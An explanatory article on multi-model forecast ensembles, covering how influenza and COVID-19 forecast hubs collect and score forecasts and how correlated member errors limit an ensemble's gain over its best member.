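# When Multi-Model Forecast Ensembles Beat Their Members: Evidence from Influenza, COVID-19 and Climate, and What It Implies for Combining AI Systems

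## What a forecast hub collects and how its forecasts are scored

A multi-model ensemble combines the forecasts of several models, called its members, into one forecast. Epidemiologists use ensembles for influenza and COVID-19, climate scientists use them for next season's rainfall and for temperatures at the end of the century, and researchers have begun to build them from AI systems. In each field, the practical problem is how to get one forecast from several that disagree. A health agency, for example, might have forty forecasts of next month's deaths but have to publish one.

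For much of the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had to decide each week how to use forecasts from many models. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) reports that an average of 41 models a week supplied forecasts of deaths over the first ten months of 2021. CDC published a combination of the forecasts rather than the model it trusted most. Anyone can now check how good that choice was because teams submitted their forecasts through a forecast hub, a project that collects forecasts of the same targets from many teams in one format, archives them before the outcome is known, scores them and combines them.

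### How a hub turns many files into one forecast

The organisers first fix the targets, each of which is one quantity in one place for one date. For example, in *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a "one week ahead" forecast of deaths submitted between Tuesday 6 October and Monday 12 October 2020 referred to the change in Johns Hopkins University's cumulative death count from Saturday 10 October to Saturday 17 October. The hub also asked for unconditional forecasts, which were supposed to allow for any future change in policy or behaviour, but in practice most models included assumptions about these changes.

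Each team then submits a predictive distribution, which gives probabilities for all possible values, and hubs usually store it as a list of quantiles. A quantile is the value below which the outcome should fall with a stated probability. For deaths, the US hub used 23 levels: 0.01, 0.025, then 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, then 0.975 and 0.99. A team that enters 1,400 at the 0.9 level is giving a 90% chance of 1,400 deaths or fewer. The values at 0.25 and 0.75 bound the 50% interval, and those at 0.025 and 0.975 bound the 95% interval. A team that covered fifty states and the nation for four weeks ahead filled in 4 × 51 × 23 = 4,692 numbers. Teams could forecast cases for more than 3,000 counties, so the hub cut the list for cases to seven levels to keep the files manageable. The format doesn't record the shape of the tails beyond the outermost quantiles or how one outcome varies with another.

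Forecasts for the weekly ensemble were due on Monday. Software checked on arrival that each file had matching dates, used the agreed quantile levels and was no more than two days old. The US hub added any forecast that passed these checks to the pool, however implausible the forecast or inexperienced the forecaster. Many newer hubs run on the hubverse, an open-source set of standards and tools, whose checks also catch quantiles that cross, such as a 0.9 quantile below the 0.8 one, according to Hubverse (2025).

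Accepted files went into a public archive that recorded when each one arrived and kept both versions if a team found a bug and resubmitted. Of the 3,555 submissions that Cramer, Ray and colleagues examined, 230 arrived or changed more than a day after the deadline. In each case, the team attested that it was fixing an error and had used no newer data. The archive makes hub evidence better than the usual paper, in which modellers test their own model on an epidemic that is already over.

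The hub then combined its members' forecasts of weekly deaths into an ensemble. At each quantile level, it used the mean of the members' forecasts for the first weeks and the median from late July 2020. CDC put the ensemble on its website every week. In December 2021 it stopped publicising forecasts of cases because they were too unreliable.

States revise their counts, sometimes heavily, before forecasts are scored. Cramer, Ray and colleagues scored every forecast against the figures as of 16 November 2021 and left out data first published in the two weeks before that date. They also dropped eleven observations in which a state's revisions had produced a negative number of deaths.

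### Where hubs came from

Since the mid-1990s, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project has had climate modelling centres run the same experiments and share the results in a common form. Epidemiology started later, with a contest. CDC's first influenza challenge, in 2013–14, drew thirteen forecasts from nine teams, who predicted the start, peak, length and intensity of the season every two weeks. *Results from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Predict the 2013–2014...* (Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues, 2016) reports that three judges scored the entries, partly on how clearly the teams explained their methods, and that the winner received $75,000. In the first round, one of the thirteen forecasts put the peak within a week of its true date. Two years later the challenge had fourteen models from eleven teams, and the organisers averaged them into an ensemble, according to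 *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*. The contest, now called FluSight, has run every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when there was little influenza to forecast.

COVID-19 modelling began without any such structure. Reich, Lessler and Funk contrast the scattered early efforts with the response to weather emergencies, which national and international agencies coordinate. CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. For the first month, its staff downloaded forecasts from the teams' own websites and reformatted them by hand. A European hub on the same pattern followed in March 2021.

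Forecast hubs have kept running since the COVID-19 emergency ended. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly two dozen were using the hubverse tools by October 2025. CDC still runs FluSight, and in autumn 2026 it updated its *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2025) and its *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026), which cover respiratory syncytial virus. The COVID-19 hub now takes forecasts of hospital admissions and emergency visits. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) has a hub called RespiCast, which dates from November 2023 according to Hubverse's *Presentations*, and a second project, RespiCompass, for longer-range scenarios. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes one of the smaller national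 efforts, which ran eight models of doctors' consultations and hospital admissions.

### The baseline and the weighted interval score

An error of fifty deaths is poor in a quiet July and excellent in a January surge, so hubs compare each model's score with that of a baseline, a naive forecast that any serious model should beat. The US COVID-19 hub's baseline used the latest week's reported deaths as its median and based its spread on the size of past week-to-week changes. FluSight's baseline also carries the last value forward.

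The score itself is usually the weighted interval score (WIS). Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out how to apply it to hub forecasts. It starts from a single interval. Take a central interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome *y* with probability 1 − α. Its interval score is

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

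The first term charges for width. The other two charge for a miss, in proportion to its distance, and the charge is steeper for intervals that promised more certainty. WIS combines *K* such intervals with the error of the median *m*:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

With 23 quantiles, *K* is 11. Scores are in the units of the outcome, here deaths, and lower is better. A forecast that puts all its probability on one number has a WIS equal to its absolute error. The score is proper, so forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe.

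To see the trade-off, suppose two teams report only three quantiles, at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. That leaves one interval, with α = 0.5, and the score is half the median's error, plus a quarter of the interval's width, plus the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, if it does, all divided by 1.5. One team submits a narrow forecast of 950, 1,000 and 1,050 deaths, and the other a wide forecast of 600, 1,000 and 1,400.

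| Forecast | Outcome | Half of median error | Quarter of width | Distance of miss | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1,100 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 83 |
| Wide | 1,100 | 50 | 200 | 0 | 167 |
| Narrow | 1,400 | 200 | 25 | 350 | 383 |
| Wide | 1,400 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 267 |

At 1,100 deaths, the narrow forecast's interval misses the outcome and the wide one's contains it, yet the narrow forecast scores twice as well. The wide forecast scores better only if deaths exceed 1,225 or fall below 775. A team therefore cannot get a good WIS just by making its intervals very wide, and one small miss does not ruin its score.

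Whether this tolerance is desirable depends on how the forecast will be used. The earlier influenza challenges used versions of the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to what happened. Bracher and colleagues compared two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190. One had expected 60 with a standard deviation of 31, the other 80 with a standard deviation of 27. The first got a slightly better logarithmic score because its tail was a little fatter. The second got a better WIS, 87.8 against 103.9, because it was closer, and they argue that a hospital planning beds would have preferred it. But when they rescored 26 models from the 2016–17 influenza season, two models with good central forecasts and tails that were far too thin did comparatively well on WIS and exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score. They suggest the logarithmic score may be the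 better test when a single badly misjudged forecast would have severe consequences.

WIS also grows with the size of the quantity being forecast, so large states and high-count weeks dominate any average. Bracher and colleagues defend this, arguing that it is worse to forecast 200 deaths when 400 occur than to forecast 2 when 4 occur. Cramer, Ray and colleagues still left national totals out of their averages because of this dependence on scale.

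### Relative WIS

Teams come and go, and they skip weeks. A team that forecast only the quiet summer would have a splendid average WIS for no good reason. Relative WIS corrects for this by comparing every pair of models on the targets that both of them forecast. According to *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater data, a model's relative skill is the geometric mean of all its pairwise score ratios. Dividing by the baseline's skill then sets the baseline at exactly 1:

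$$\theta_i=\left(\prod_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\overline{WIS}_i}{\overline{WIS}_j}\right)^{1/M},\qquad \text{relative WIS}_i=\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here *M* is the number of models, including the baseline, and each ratio uses only the targets both models forecast. Suppose team A forecasts ten quiet weeks with an average WIS of 8, where the baseline averages 10. Team B forecasts the whole year and averages 30, where the baseline averages 50. On A's ten weeks, B averages 5. A looks far better on the raw averages. The pairwise ratios are 0.8 for A against the baseline, 0.6 for B against the baseline and 1.6 for A against B, and the formula gives a relative WIS of 0.85 for A and 0.56 for B. A's relative WIS is worse than its 0.8 ratio to the baseline because B did much better in the same weeks.

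A relative WIS of 0.61, the figure for the US ensemble's forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, therefore means about 39% less error than the baseline after adjusting for the difficulty of the targets. The score depends on the baseline used. *EpiFlow* uses a standard time-series model (ARIMA), while the US hubs carry the last value forward, so a 0.8 in one evaluation does not represent the same performance as a 0.8 in the other.

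### Coverage and calibration

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside a forecast interval, and it should match the interval's stated level. A 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time. Calibration is the more general agreement, at every level, between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. A model can be too cautious at one level and too confident at another. Cramer, Ray and colleagues report that the 50% intervals of one model, UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM, contained 70% of outcomes while its 95% intervals contained 91%, so the 50% intervals were much too wide and the 95% intervals slightly too narrow.

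A model can raise its coverage just by widening its intervals. In the 2016–17 influenza data, one model's 80% intervals contained every outcome, which is a fault because anyone relying on them would have prepared for a wider range than necessary. Coverage alone cannot distinguish a sharp forecaster from a vague one, so hubs report it alongside WIS.

Misses cluster, so coverage averaged over many weeks can hide poor coverage in the weeks when a hospital most needs the forecast. Across all fifty states and 79 weeks, the US ensemble's 95% intervals for deaths contained the actual number 90% of the time, but during particular waves in North Dakota and Florida they did so less than 80% of the time. In the 2025–26 influenza season, the FluSight ensemble's intervals failed to capture both the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January, according to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026).

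### Three things "beats its members" can mean

The claim that an ensemble beat its members can mean three things. The weakest is that its WIS was lower than the mean of the members' scores. This is the agency's gain over choosing a model at random, and averaging nearly guarantees it. A stronger claim is that the ensemble beat the member the agency could have picked beforehand, such as last season's leader or the model with the lowest WIS over the past twelve weeks. This comparison matches the agency's actual decision, but evaluations report it least directly. The strongest claim is that the ensemble beat the member that proved best in hindsight. The agency could not have known which member that would be, so an ensemble can fail this test and still have been the right thing to publish. The following sections specify which comparison each claim uses.

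In FluSight's 2025–26 season, CDC scored 39 models and the ensemble came seventh. It did much better than the typical model but worse than the best model in hindsight. The ranking doesn't show whether the ensemble would have beaten a model picked beforehand, because it doesn't show whether CDC would have chosen any of the six models that ranked above it in November 2025. CDC's *Behind the Model*, an explainer on the COVID-19 hub, says it is hard to predict when an individual model will do better than the ensemble.

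The best member in hindsight can be chosen once for the whole period or separately for each target. The US ensemble for COVID-19 deaths had the lowest relative WIS of all 28 models over the 79 weeks, so it beat the best member chosen for the whole period. On individual targets, however, it produced the best forecast less often than any other model.

The ranked models can also differ from the ensemble's members. Evaluators score only models that submitted regularly, and CDC's cutoff for 2025–26 was 75% of the forecast targets. Ten models that contributed to the FluSight ensemble missed that cutoff, so the ranking does not compare the ensemble with all of its members.

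## Why averaging forecasts reduces error, and how shared errors limit the gain

Suppose three teams forecast 900, 1,000 and 1,400 deaths for next week, so that their average is 1,100. If 1,200 people die, the average misses by 100, which is better than all three teams, who miss by 300, 200 and 200. If 1,450 people die, the average misses by 350, while the team that forecast 1,400 misses by only 50. In both cases, the squared error of the average is lower than the average of the teams' squared errors, and this is true for any outcome as long as the forecasts differ.

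### The error of an average

Call the members' forecasts $f_1,\dots,f_N$, their mean $\bar f$ and the outcome $y$. Each member's error is its distance from the mean plus the mean's own error:

$$f_i-y=(f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$$

Squaring both sides gives two squares and a cross term, $2(f_i-\bar f)(\bar f-y)$. The cross terms add up to zero over the members because the members' distances from their own mean do. Taking the average over members and rearranging leaves

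$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(f_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this identity for groups of neural networks that learn the same task. The last term is the members' spread, the average squared distance between each member and the mean. The squared error of the average therefore equals the members' average squared error minus their spread. For the three teams:

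| Deaths | Members' average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average | Miss of the average | Miss of the best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 56,667 | 46,667 | 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,450 | 169,167 | 46,667 | 122,500 | 350 | 50 |

The spread can't be negative, so the averaged forecast's error is never larger than its members' average error, though it can still be larger than the best member's. The identity also holds for unequal weights, as long as none is negative and they add up to one.

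The spread is the same in both rows because it doesn't depend on the outcome, so an agency can calculate it on the day the forecasts arrive. The members' average squared error can never be smaller than their spread, so members that disagree widely about a target will do badly on it on average. A small spread doesn't guarantee a small error, because members that learned from the same data can agree closely and all be wrong. In a small experiment, Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to choose training examples. They trained five networks on a simple function and, at each step, added the example on which the networks disagreed most, out of 800 candidates. The networks learned faster than with randomly chosen examples.

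More disagreement among members improves an ensemble only when the benefit outweighs the loss in the members' own accuracy. In another test, Krogh and Vedelsby withheld 40 of the 200 training examples from each network, a different 40 each time, to make the networks disagree more. The ensemble was no more accurate than one whose networks had seen all 200, because each network had less to learn from. In other versions of the test, withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

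On absolute error, the average forecast does better than its members do on average only when the outcome falls between their forecasts. At 1,450 deaths, all three teams were too low, and the average forecast missed by 350, the same as the teams' average miss. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines penalties of this kind, one for each quantile. An ensemble that averages its members' quantiles therefore never has a worse WIS than its members do on average, and it gains at each level where their quantiles lie on both sides of the outcome. A median ensemble can do worse than its members do on average. If three members forecast 100, 100 and 400 and the outcome is 400, the median misses by 300 and the members miss by 200 on average.

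Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, write out the same identity for yes-or-no events with AI systems as the members, and cite a more general theory that covers the logarithmic score. The gain on that score depends on whether the event occurs. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Compared with the average of their individual scores, a combined forecast of 0.7 reduces squared error by 0.04 whether or not the event occurs. It improves the logarithmic score by 0.04 if the event occurs and by 0.29 if it doesn't, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes the 0.9 forecast when the event doesn't occur.

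### When the average beats the better of two forecasts

An agency that knows which of its models is usually best has little use for a combination that beats only the average member. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, found that whether a combination can beat both of its component forecasts depends on how accurate the two are and how strongly their errors correlate.

Take two unbiased forecasts, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average. Measure accuracy by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, and choose units in which the better forecast has an error of 1 and the worse one an error of $k$. If their errors have a correlation of $r$, the average squared error of the plain average is

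$$\frac{1+k^2+2rk}{4}$$

The average beats the better forecast when this is below 1, that is, when

$$k^2+2rk<3,\qquad\text{or}\qquad k<\sqrt{r^2+3}-r$$

If two forecasts have independent errors, their plain average can beat the better one even when the worse one's error is up to 73% larger. At an error correlation of 0.6, the worse one's error can be only 23% larger, and at 0.9 only 5% larger. When errors are strongly correlated, a plain average therefore helps only if the two models are almost equally good.

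Bates and Granger's own example was close to this ideal. They had two statistical forecasts of the miles that airline passengers would fly in each month of 1953, and Liu and Vasnev (2026) reprint the monthly errors in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*. The two methods had average squared errors of 196 and 188, and their plain average had 150. The errors have a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, the plain average beats the better method as long as the worse method's root-mean-square error is less than 26% larger, and here it was only 2% larger. The gain came mostly from a few months in which the methods erred in opposite directions. In July, for example, one forecast was 24 too high and the other 10 too low. In March and April both were about 20 too low, and so was their average.

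Bates and Granger then derived unequal weights that in theory make the combined forecast at least as accurate as the better of the two, but forecasters have to estimate these weights from past errors.

For larger groups, Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, derived a condition that is enough to put the plain average ahead of the best member in nearly all practical cases. The members' average error correlation must be no higher than

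$$\frac{N\,(v_{\min}/v_{\max})-1}{N-1}$$

where $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest average squared errors among the members. With 28 members, the worst of which has a root-mean-square error 1.5 times the best one's, the limit is 0.42. This is stricter than necessary because it treats every member as if it were as bad as the worst. Käso also offers a looser limit, which replaces the worst squared error with the midpoint between best and worst. It comes to 0.60 here, and Käso expects the average to win in most cases below it. Both limits barely change once there are more than about ten members. A hub that wants to beat its best model would gain more from members of similar skill and less similar errors than from a longer list of members.

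### The effective number of members

Now take $N$ unbiased members that are equally good, each with an error variance of $s^2$, and suppose every pair has an error correlation of $r$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are $N$ variances of $s^2$ and $N(N-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, and averaging divides the total by $N^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{Ns^2+N(N-1)rs^2}{N^2}=s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

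As $N$ grows, the second part shrinks towards zero and the first part stays. No number of members can bring the variance below $rs^2$.

Real members are never equally good, but Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) proved in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that the formula can still be used. If $s^2$ is the members' average variance and $r$ is their average covariance divided by that variance, the formula gives the exact expected squared error for any group size, averaged over all groups of that size. A particular group may still do much better or worse. Käso points out that the covariances quickly outweigh the variances as members are added. In an average of ten forecasts, the members' own variances have a total weight of 10% and the covariances between them have 90%.

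The same result can be put as a number of forecasters. $N$ independent members would have an averaged variance of $s^2/N$. Setting $s^2/N_{\text{eff}}$ equal to the correlated variance and solving gives the effective number of members:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

The idea goes back to Clemen and Winkler (1985), who showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources gives the same information as a smaller number of independent ones. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Clemen and Winkler calculated the uncertainty left after a decision-maker consults several equally correlated experts, then solved for the number of independent experts who would leave the same uncertainty.

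| Error correlation | Effective number, 5 members | Effective number, 28 members | Limit for any number | Error left with 28 members, as a share of one member's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 28 | none | 19% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 95% |

The last column gives the root-mean-square error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective number. At a correlation of 0.6, averaging five members reduces the error almost as much as averaging 28.

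### Shared bias

All of this assumes that the members are unbiased. Granger (2001) recalled that the 1969 paper made the weights add up to one on that assumption, so that the combination would be unbiased too. If the members have biases, the average squared error of their mean gains another term:

$$\bar b^2+s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

Here $\bar b$ is the members' average bias and $s^2$ is the variance of their errors around their biases. Suppose each of 28 members forecasts 30 deaths too few on average, with independent errors of about 40 around that bias. Each member's typical error is then 50, and the ensemble's is 31, nearly all of it bias. Biases cancel only if they point in different directions. If half the members were 30 too low on average and half 30 too high, the ensemble's typical error would be about 8.

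Some shared biases change sign. Models that extend the recent trend tend to forecast too low while an epidemic speeds up and too high when it turns. These errors may average out over a season, making each model look unbiased. But the models still err in the same direction in the same weeks, so these errors appear in the formula as error correlation.

### How correlated the COVID-19 models' errors were

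Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured error correlation among models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub that forecast weekly cases one week ahead between July 2020 and December 2022. For each pair of models with at least a year of forecasts in common, they calculated the correlation between the models' residuals, the forecasts minus the reported counts. The average was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into clusters with similar errors, the average within clusters was 0.82 with three clusters and 0.91 with four. They concluded that the ensemble consisted of a few families of models rather than dozens of independent forecasts.

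Part of the rise from 0.60 to 0.82 comes from the clustering method, which groups the models with the most similar errors. This makes the correlation within clusters higher than the overall average even when the families aren't very distinct, so 0.60 is the figure to use in the formulas above. Dudley and Eisenberg checked that the families weren't a product of their strict entry rules. When they relaxed the rules to admit 58 models and allowed 20 clusters, the first cluster still contained 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86.

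Dudley and Eisenberg then compared the hub with an ideal ensemble of 28 unbiased models whose errors are independent, each with an error of 0.95 relative to the baseline. They divided 0.95 by 28 to get 0.03, a 97% improvement on the baseline. The hub's actual ensemble for COVID-19 deaths improved on the baseline by 34%.

This calculation has a mistake. Averaging $N$ independent forecasts divides the variance of the error by $N$, but relative absolute error measures the error's typical size, which is divided only by √N. The ideal relative error is therefore 0.95/√28, or about 0.18, an improvement of 82%. The gap between the ideal and actual errors is smaller than reported but still large, and the main argument still holds. By the corrected formula, 28 of these weak models with an error correlation of 0.3 would reach a relative error of about 0.54. The real ensemble reached 0.66, although most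 of its members were better than these weak models.

The same formula can be used to estimate the error correlation from the ensemble's gain. For deaths, the median model in the hub had a relative error of 0.87 and the ensemble had 0.66, so the squared ratio of the ensemble's error to the median model's is 0.58. Setting that equal to $r+(1-r)/28$ gives an error correlation of about 0.56, close to the 0.60 that Dudley and Eisenberg measured.

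The measured correlation of 0.60 and the calculated 0.56 agree less closely than they appear to, and the second decimal place is not meaningful. The 0.60 comes from forecasts of cases, while the 0.87 and 0.66 come from forecasts of deaths over a shorter period. The members were far from equally good, with a relative error of 0.67 for the best and 0.87 for the median model. For most of the period the hub's ensemble was a median, while the formula describes a mean. The count of 28 includes the ensemble itself and the baseline, although using 26 hardly changes the result. The measured correlation also excludes any constant bias, because the standard formula subtracts each model's average error first. The backward calculation can't separate bias from correlation, so the 0.56 would include both. It is still safe to conclude that the hub's members had strongly correlated errors and that the ensemble's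 gain was about what one would expect from that.

### Surprise and avoidable error

Forecast errors are correlated partly because forecasters copy each other or rely on the same data, and partly because unexpected changes in the reported numbers affect every forecast. If a state reports a backlog of several hundred old deaths in one week without warning, every model will be too low that week, even if the models have nothing in common.

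Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, separated the two causes. In Elliott's model, each forecaster's error is the sum of a surprise, which no one could have foreseen with the information available and which is the same for everyone, and an individual error. If the individual errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between two forecasters' errors is

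$$r=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{surprise}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{surprise}}+\sigma^2_{\text{individual}}}$$

The correlation between forecasters' errors approaches 1 as the outcome becomes harder to predict, however different the forecasters are. For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5, and two forecasters each give a probability that differs from it by 0.1, in independent random directions. Each forecaster's error is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. Both errors share the outcome's variance of 0.25, and each forecaster's own deviation adds a variance of 0.01, so the errors correlate at 0.25/0.26, or 0.96.

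These two forecasters make completely independent mistakes, so averaging their forecasts removes half of the avoidable error. A single forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.26, the average of the two has 0.255, and a perfect forecaster would have 0.25. Yet the formula for the effective number gives only 1.02 independent forecasters, which makes the second seem almost useless.

A measured correlation can also contain mistakes that the forecasters share and could have avoided, for example if all of them use the same flawed data. Averaging doesn't remove these either, but better models or better data would. The expected squared error of the average is then

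$$\sigma^2_{\text{surprise}}+\sigma^2_{\text{shared mistake}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{individual}}}{N}$$

The correlation between members combines the first two terms, so a hub can't use it to decide whether to look for different models or accept that the target is unpredictable.

Diebold and colleagues studied forecasts from 1968 to 2023 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 economists forecast the US economy each quarter. For forecasts one quarter ahead, they estimated an error correlation of 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation. Averaging many forecasters could therefore remove up to about 20% of the squared error for growth and about 40% for inflation. Diebold and colleagues attribute the difference to a stronger consensus about growth.

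Their own estimates suggest another explanation. A single forecaster's average squared error was 18.6 for growth and 3.7 for inflation, in squared percentage points. Multiplying each by one minus the correlation between forecasters' errors gives the part that averaging can remove, which is 3.7 for growth and 1.5 for inflation. In percentage points, then, the economists disagreed more about growth than about inflation. Their shared error was also much larger for growth, 14.9 against 2.1, and much of it probably came from events that forecasters could not foresee, since growth is hard to predict even a few quarters ahead.

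Large surprises also make good and bad methods look alike. In a simulation, Elliott combined three forecasters, one much better than the other two. When surprises were about as large as the best forecaster's own errors, the plain average had a squared error 26% higher than a combination that gave the best forecaster most of the weight. When surprises were three times as large, the difference was 2%, although the forecasters were as good as before. A small gap between an ensemble and its best member can therefore mean that the target was hard to predict, rather than that the two were equally skilful.

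For the same reason, low error correlation alone doesn't make a model useful to an ensemble. Dudley and Eisenberg want hubs to give credit to models whose errors differ from the ensemble's, but a model's errors can differ simply because it is erratic. If the independent errors of the two forecasters above were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the correlation between their total errors would fall from 0.96 to 0.74, but the expected squared error of their average would rise from 0.255 to 0.295. Dudley and Eisenberg also require that a model's independent contribution beat a naive forecast, which would exclude the noisiest models but not the moderately noisy ones. Measuring how much a member improves the ensemble's score addresses the problem more directly.

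One way to estimate how much of a shared error was avoidable is to compare pairs of models. A surprise affects every model that forecasts the same target, so if surprises were the main cause of correlation, all pairs of similarly accurate models would have similar correlations. Dudley and Eisenberg found families of models with correlations above 0.9, but weak or even negative correlations between families. This suggests that much of the error came from the methods and data that models in a family shared, and they note that most COVID-19 models relied on the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. The evidence is weaker because the period in which both models made forecasts differed from pair to pair. One model's errors correlated positively with a second model's and negatively with a third's, even though the second and third were strongly correlated with each other.

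Another way is to look for a pattern in the ensemble's past errors. If last month's error helps to predict this month's, part of this month's error was avoidable, because forecasters could have corrected for it. The average of the airline forecasts, for example, was too high in every month from June to December 1953. Liu and Vasnev added half of the previous month's error to each new average forecast, which cut the average squared error from 150 to 103, a bigger improvement than averaging had brought. A correction of one half suits these twelve months well, so hindsight may account for some of the gain, but Liu and Vasnev found that about one half was also a good starting point for the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

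This test is harder to run on an epidemic hub's forecasts. Forecasts for four weeks ahead overlap, so one unforeseeable event can spoil several in a row and make the errors look predictable when they weren't. The counts also get revised, so the hub may not know the size of last week's error when it has to publish the next forecast.

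## How often the influenza and COVID-19 ensembles beat their members

### COVID-19 deaths in the United States

Cramer and colleagues scored 79 weeks of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's death forecasts, from late April 2020 to late October 2021, a period that included several waves of the pandemic. The forecasts covered 55 places (the nation, the fifty states, the District of Columbia and three territories). Across the states, the ensemble had a relative weighted interval score (WIS) of 0.61. The 26 other models that submitted often enough to get a score, excluding the baseline, had relative WIS values from 0.63 to 3.17, with a median of about 0.89, so the ensemble had roughly 31% less error than a typical model. Its WIS was also lower than the average of all the models in every week, which is not guaranteed for a median ensemble.

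The ensemble only narrowly beat the members that proved best in hindsight. Its error was 3% lower than that of UMass-MechBayes, which had a relative WIS of 0.63, and 5% lower than that of Karlen-pypm, which had 0.64. Margins this small could be due to chance, because a model that misses a wave in one state tends to miss it for several weeks, and often in other states too. The 79 weeks of forecasts therefore provide far fewer independent tests than there are forecasts. Cramer and colleagues cite this correlation as one reason the models are hard to compare rigorously. It is safer to conclude that the ensemble was as accurate as its best members than that it was more accurate.

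The ensemble was more consistent than the other models, however. When Cramer and colleagues ranked all the forecasts for each place, week and horizon, the ensemble was in the top half more than 75% of the time. No other model did this, although every other model ranked first more often. Some models with very narrow distributions, such as JHUAPL-Bucky and PSI-DRAFT, ranked mostly in the top or bottom quarter, because they scored very well when the outcome fell where they predicted and very badly when it didn't. A median of many forecasts is rarely that narrow, so it seldom ranks first or last.

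The ensemble was also the only model to beat the baseline in all 55 places. Its relative WIS was 0.4 in New York and New Jersey but 0.9 in Vermont, where it barely improved on the baseline. It was less dependable when deaths were changing quickly. Nine of 26 other models beat it in its worst week for one-week-ahead forecasts, in January 2021, and 15 of 26 beat it in its worst week for four-week-ahead forecasts, in December 2020.

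Combining the forecasts improved calibration too. The typical model's 95% intervals contained about 78% of outcomes, while the ensemble's contained 90%. The ensemble's 50% intervals contained 53%, and it was the only model within five percentage points of nominal coverage at both levels.

Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) applied a stricter test in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, with less favourable results. They examined the hub's four-week-ahead forecasts of deaths in 2021, using only the 1,572 state-week combinations that every model in their comparison had forecast. They used a method developed for assessing human experts. If a model's quantiles are right, 5% of outcomes should fall below its 0.05 quantile, 20% between that and its 0.25 quantile, and so on. The method calculates how likely the observed departures from these shares would be if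 the quantiles were right, and rejects the model if that probability is below 5%.

Only six of the 22 individual models typically passed the calibration test. The hub's ensemble failed in 12 of 49 states, when a perfectly calibrated forecaster would fail in two or three. The test probably exaggerates the miscalibration because it treats the weeks as independent. Four-week-ahead forecasts that miss a wave miss it for several weeks in a row, so even a forecaster who is well calibrated over many waves would fail too often in a single year.

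Using their own score, Colonna and colleagues also found that most models did worse than the baseline, whereas 18 of the 28 beat it on relative WIS. Their score gives calibration far more weight than narrowness, which favours a cautious forecast such as the baseline. The hub's ensemble did well on both measures, so its good result doesn't depend on the choice of WIS.

### Cases and deaths in Europe

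The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub did the same for 32 countries. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) evaluated its first year, from March 2021 to March 2022. They gave each model one score for every combination of country, target and horizon it forecast. The ensemble beat 83% of the members' 886 scores for cases and 91% of their 763 scores for deaths. So an agency that picked a model at random for one country and horizon would usually have done worse than the ensemble.

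The members were weaker than in the United States. Their median relative WIS was 1.04, so a typical model was slightly worse than the baseline. The ensemble's median was 0.71, about 32% lower, which shows that mediocre models can still combine into a useful forecast. The gain was close to the one for US deaths.

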